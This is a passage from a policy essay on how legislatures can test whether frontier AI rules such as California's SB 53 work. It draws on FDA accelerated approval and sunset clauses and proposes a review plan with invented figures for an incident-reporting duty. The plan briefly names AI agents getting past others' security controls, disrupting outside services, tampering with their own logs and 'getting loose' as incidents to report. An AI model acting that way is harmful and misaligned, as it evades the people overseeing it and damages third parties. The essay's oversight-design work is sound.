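The longest-running American example of this approach is accelerated drug approval, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 1992. A company normally has to show that its drug works before selling it. For a serious disease, the FDA can instead approve a drug because it changes a *surrogate endpoint*, such as the size of a tumour, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

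A surrogate endpoint plays much the same part as a working mechanism, and the CAST heart-drug trial showed how badly one can mislead.

*Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, covers 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 43% had shown a benefit to patients in confirmatory trials. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% were off the market, and 15% were still undecided.

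Those percentages imply that the FDA converted at least nine of the 46 without a confirmed benefit. This happened partly because the test got easier. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, only 40% were based on evidence that patients lived longer. Most of the others were based on a further surrogate, such as the time before the cancer grew. A legislature could likewise promise to judge a rule by its outcomes and then accept published documents instead when the review is due.

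Early approval has also done a lot of good. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates what patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, gained because the FDA did not wait for outcome evidence before approving drugs. The study covers 90 approvals and about 179,000 patients, 45% of whom received a drug that lengthens life. Together the patients gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion.

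Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of those gains. If rules are like cancer drugs in this respect, most of the benefit of a lenient standard will come from a few rules, and nobody will know beforehand which ones.

### Late trials and the 2022 reform

Drug companies have often been slow to find out whether their drugs work. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one overdue trial, and four had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. The public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials. A separate study, described by HCPLive, found that 54 of 100 trials were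 late.

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of initial approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Drugs that turned out to lengthen life were also converted faster, in 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for other drugs. Delay is therefore mild evidence that a drug has little benefit.

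Congress changed the law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA must now set the conditions of the follow-up study by the day it approves the drug, and it can require the study to be under way by then. It can withdraw the drug through a faster procedure if the study fails or the company does not pursue it with due diligence. Another part of the U.S. Code requires companies to report their progress every 180 days and the FDA to publish the reports. It is too early to credit the reform with much, and the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 among the approvals AACR describes.

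The same arrangement is harder to apply to frontier AI rules for two reasons. A drug company can run a trial to find out whether its drug works, but no trial could measure SB 53's effect on catastrophes. A drug company also has a reason to finish its study because it wants to keep its approval, whereas an AI company may want the rule to lapse.

### What happens when laws have expiry dates

A *sunset clause* makes a law or an agency expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the 1970s and 1980s, 35 American states passed sunset laws covering many of their agencies. Few agencies ended as a result, and some states later repealed their sunset laws, according to Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision*.

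There seems to be no good count of how often individual rules lapse. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) noted how little empirical research existed despite all the theory. The low number of agency closures is also hard to interpret. The reviews may have improved the agencies, the agencies may have deserved to survive, or renewal may have become a habit.

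Texas offers some support for the more favourable reading. Its sunset commission has saved the state $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). But a review can save money without showing whether a programme achieved its purpose.

Jones and Quandt (2025) studied state sunset laws from 1963 to 2022. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of their results by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, reports that expiry dates for agencies brought the most consistent gains. Dates for individual rules reportedly helped only when legislators reviewed the rules seriously and a rule lapsed unless they acted; otherwise the dates became symbolic. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which campaigns on such questions, but the finding is plausible and not especially favorable to sunset clauses.

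Legislators often don't examine rules seriously. Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) notes that debates on renewal may be short, poorly attended and based on poor information. It recommends that an independent reviewer report to the legislature before the debate.

An expiry date can still help a bill pass. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) suggests that temporary laws help opposing parties compromise. A legislator who thinks SB 53 is probably useless may be more willing to accept a stronger version for three years than a weak one permanently.

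Automatic expiry is risky for a rule against catastrophes, because a useful rule could lapse in a busy legislative session when nobody was paying attention. Accelerated approval avoids this by requiring the FDA to find one of the grounds in the law before it withdraws a drug. Similarly, instead of setting an expiry date, a legislature could make a rule lapse when a reviewer finds that it has failed, unless legislators vote to keep it.

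### Reviews already written into frontier AI rules

California has part of such a system. A yearly incident summary and a yearly review of definitions, both due to start in 2027, will give the legislature regular occasions to reexamine SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the definitions need this review because better training methods could produce dangerous models below the law's computing threshold, and some existing models, such as DeepSeek's, already fell below it. Companies must also update their frameworks at least once a year, so an appraiser will be able to compare successive versions.

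The incident summary could mislead a reviewer. The law, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of reporting to the state, and the federal rule need not require that reports go to California. If the federal government adopted such a rule, the state's incident count could fall sharply even if nothing had become safer. The reviewer would need copies of the federal reports.

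The EU's AI Act gives regulators more ways to learn. It requires regular reviews of the legislation, and the Commission can change some details through secondary rules without reopening the Act. It also obliges member states to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from certain duties. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Britain's financial regulator in 2016. More than 70 jurisdictions have copied it, but the AI Act is the first law to make sandboxes compulsory for EU member states.

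A sandbox could help regulators test a frontier AI rule if they varied the rule within it. One developer might send the AI Office automatic alerts while another filled in a form, and officials could see which method gave them more information. But companies may hesitate to take part, because a sandbox under the AI Act might not protect them from penalties under other EU laws. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that what one company learns rarely changes a law. Somebody has to run the same tests at many companies and combine the results, and the Act lacks a clear technical basis for doing that.

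Neither law makes keeping a duty depend on what a review finds, so a legislature can read a highly critical summary and change nothing.

### Measures that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures, mainly to reveal dangers, but some would also help an appraiser judge whether a rule works.

| Measure | Use in judging a rule |
|---|---|
| Registering frontier models | A full list of launches, including quiet ones, to compare with the frameworks |
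| Reporting on models after release | Near misses that happen outside the company |
| Independent risk assessments | A check on the company's own test results |
| Reporting computing power | A measure of activity to set against the number of incidents |
| Letting courts compare developers' documents | A reason for the weakest company to catch up, and evidence of which one it is |

In February 2025 the EU had nine of the fifteen measures fully in place and the United States had one. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare companies' documents in the way the researchers propose. SB 53 has since added several of the missing measures in California.

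None of the fifteen would require a company to record what a rule changed. The record could be a short log, with one line written at each launch giving the planned date, the actual date and the reason for any difference. It would take a few minutes per launch and save an appraiser months of searching for memos.

The Magenta Book, the UK government's guidance on evaluation, added an approach called "Test and Learn" in May 2026. According to the government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), a team starts small, tests the main parts of a policy in real conditions and adapts the policy to the findings, using a theory of change throughout. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) places Test and Learn before a full assessment of a policy's impact. The approach suits the parts of a rule that officials can easily vary.

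California's four-item incident form is a good candidate for a randomised trial, although seven companies are too few for a trial of the law itself. If a wider duty brought in the 560 reports a year estimated earlier, the Office of Emergency Services could pick half of them at random and send them back with a longer list of questions. In six months it would have about 140 short reports and 140 long ones. If officials could work out the cause of the incident from 50% of the short reports and 70% of the long ones, a sample of that size would almost certainly be enough to detect the difference.

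### A review plan for one rule

Suppose the California legislature widens the incident-reporting duty in 2027 so that developers must also report any incident in which an agent gets past someone else's security controls or disrupts an outside service. The plan below would go into the same bill. Its figures are invented, but a real plan would need figures just as specific.

| When | What the reviewer does | Result needed |
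|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Collects a baseline from the previous year's test logs and publishes the plan | Usable logs from all seven developers |
| Month 6 | Finds five incidents in the logs that outsiders don't know about, and checks whether the companies reported them | At least three of five |
| Month 12 | Follows 20 reports through the Office of Emergency Services | At least five led to a warning, an investigation or a changed safeguard |
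| Month 24 | Estimates the rate of near misses, corrected for reporting | At least 30% below the baseline |
| Month 30 | Reports to the legislature | A vote, or the default, by month 36 |

From the day the bill passes, companies have to keep their existing test logs as a baseline. This is the equivalent of having the drug trial under way before approval. It can't be done later, because auditors can't check logs that have been deleted. Auditors apply the new definition of an incident to the old logs so that the same kinds of incident count in both years.

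A working duty would pass the month 6 check 94% of the time and a useless one 6%, assuming as before that companies report 80% of reportable incidents if the duty works and 20% if it doesn't. If the estimated probability that companies comply starts at 30%, a pass raises it to 87% and a failure lowers it to 3%. The five incidents should come from several companies, because one company's lawyers will probably treat all its incidents alike.

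In month 12, the reviewer checks whether anyone used the reports. The file for each of the 20 reports should show that an official understood what had happened, and it should record what that official did next. The reviewer also asks the companies that received a warning whether they made any changes they had not already planned.

The period when evidence is being gathered is also the time to check whether the rule is causing harm. For example, if staff are opening fewer internal incident tickets while the auditors find as many incidents in the logs as before, engineers have probably started writing less down.

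At month 24, the auditors search a random sample of logs without seeing the reports, then check how many of the incidents they found were also reported. That share shows roughly how complete the reports are. The number of reports can't serve as the measure, because a reporting rule changes how much companies record.

| | Year before the duty | Second year of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents the companies recorded or reported | 120 | 210 |
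| Incidents the auditors found themselves | 100 | 40 |
| Of those, already in the companies' records or reports | 30 (30%) | 28 (70%) |
| Estimated true number | 400 | 300 |
| Hours that agents worked in tests | 10 million | 15 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 40 | 20 |

Reports rose by 75% while the estimated rate halved. On these figures, a duty with no effect would pass the 30% cut-off about 5% of the time because of sampling error, and a duty that halves the rate would fail about 6% of the time. If the auditors had found only 40 incidents in the old logs instead of 100, the two error rates would be about 10% and 12%. The money is therefore better spent on the baseline than on extra checks afterwards.

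The method assumes that the incidents auditors find are as likely to be in the reports as the ones they miss. This is doubtful because obvious incidents are easier for everyone to spot. If the bias is the same in both years, it mostly cancels out in a comparison between them, but a company that learned to report only the obvious cases would look more open than it was.

A lower rate also wouldn't show that the duty caused the fall. Every developer has had reason to tighten its tests since the break-in at Hugging Face, and a baseline that includes an unusually bad period would make the following years look good even if the law had no effect. The legislature could get a partial comparison by phasing in the duty. For example, it could immediately require reports of incidents that affect outsiders, and require reports of agents tampering with their own logs a year later. If only the first kind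 fell in the first year, the duty would be a more likely explanation, whereas a fall in both would suggest better testing in general. The drawback is a year without reports of the second kind.

The Office of Emergency Services runs the reporting channel and has publicly defended its narrow scope, so it should supply records but not judge them. The State Auditor, whose job is to examine other agencies, would be a better judge, with technical staff who don't work for or sell services to the developers. Someone who opposed the bill should help set the pass marks before any results come in.

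A failed check at month 6 or 12 leads to an amendment, because it shows which link in the rule's mechanism is weak. If companies read the definition narrowly, the legislature rewrites it. If reports arrive and nobody acts on them, the office needs staff or the authority to order changes. The reviewer repeats the failed check six months later.

Repeal follows if the repeated check also fails. It also follows if both checks pass but the rate of near misses at month 24 is not at least 30% below the baseline, and a further measurement at month 30 gives the same result. In this second case, reports would be reaching people who act on them without making much difference to how often agents get loose. In either case the duty lapses at month 36 unless the legislature votes to keep it. Legislators might have good reason to keep it, for example if the reports had exposed a danger that nobody knew about,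 but they would have to say so in a recorded vote.

If the duty passes every check, it stays in force without a vote and the next review starts three years later. If the reviewer can't reach a finding because a company withheld its logs, the duty also stays in force, and the company pays a daily fine until it hands them over.
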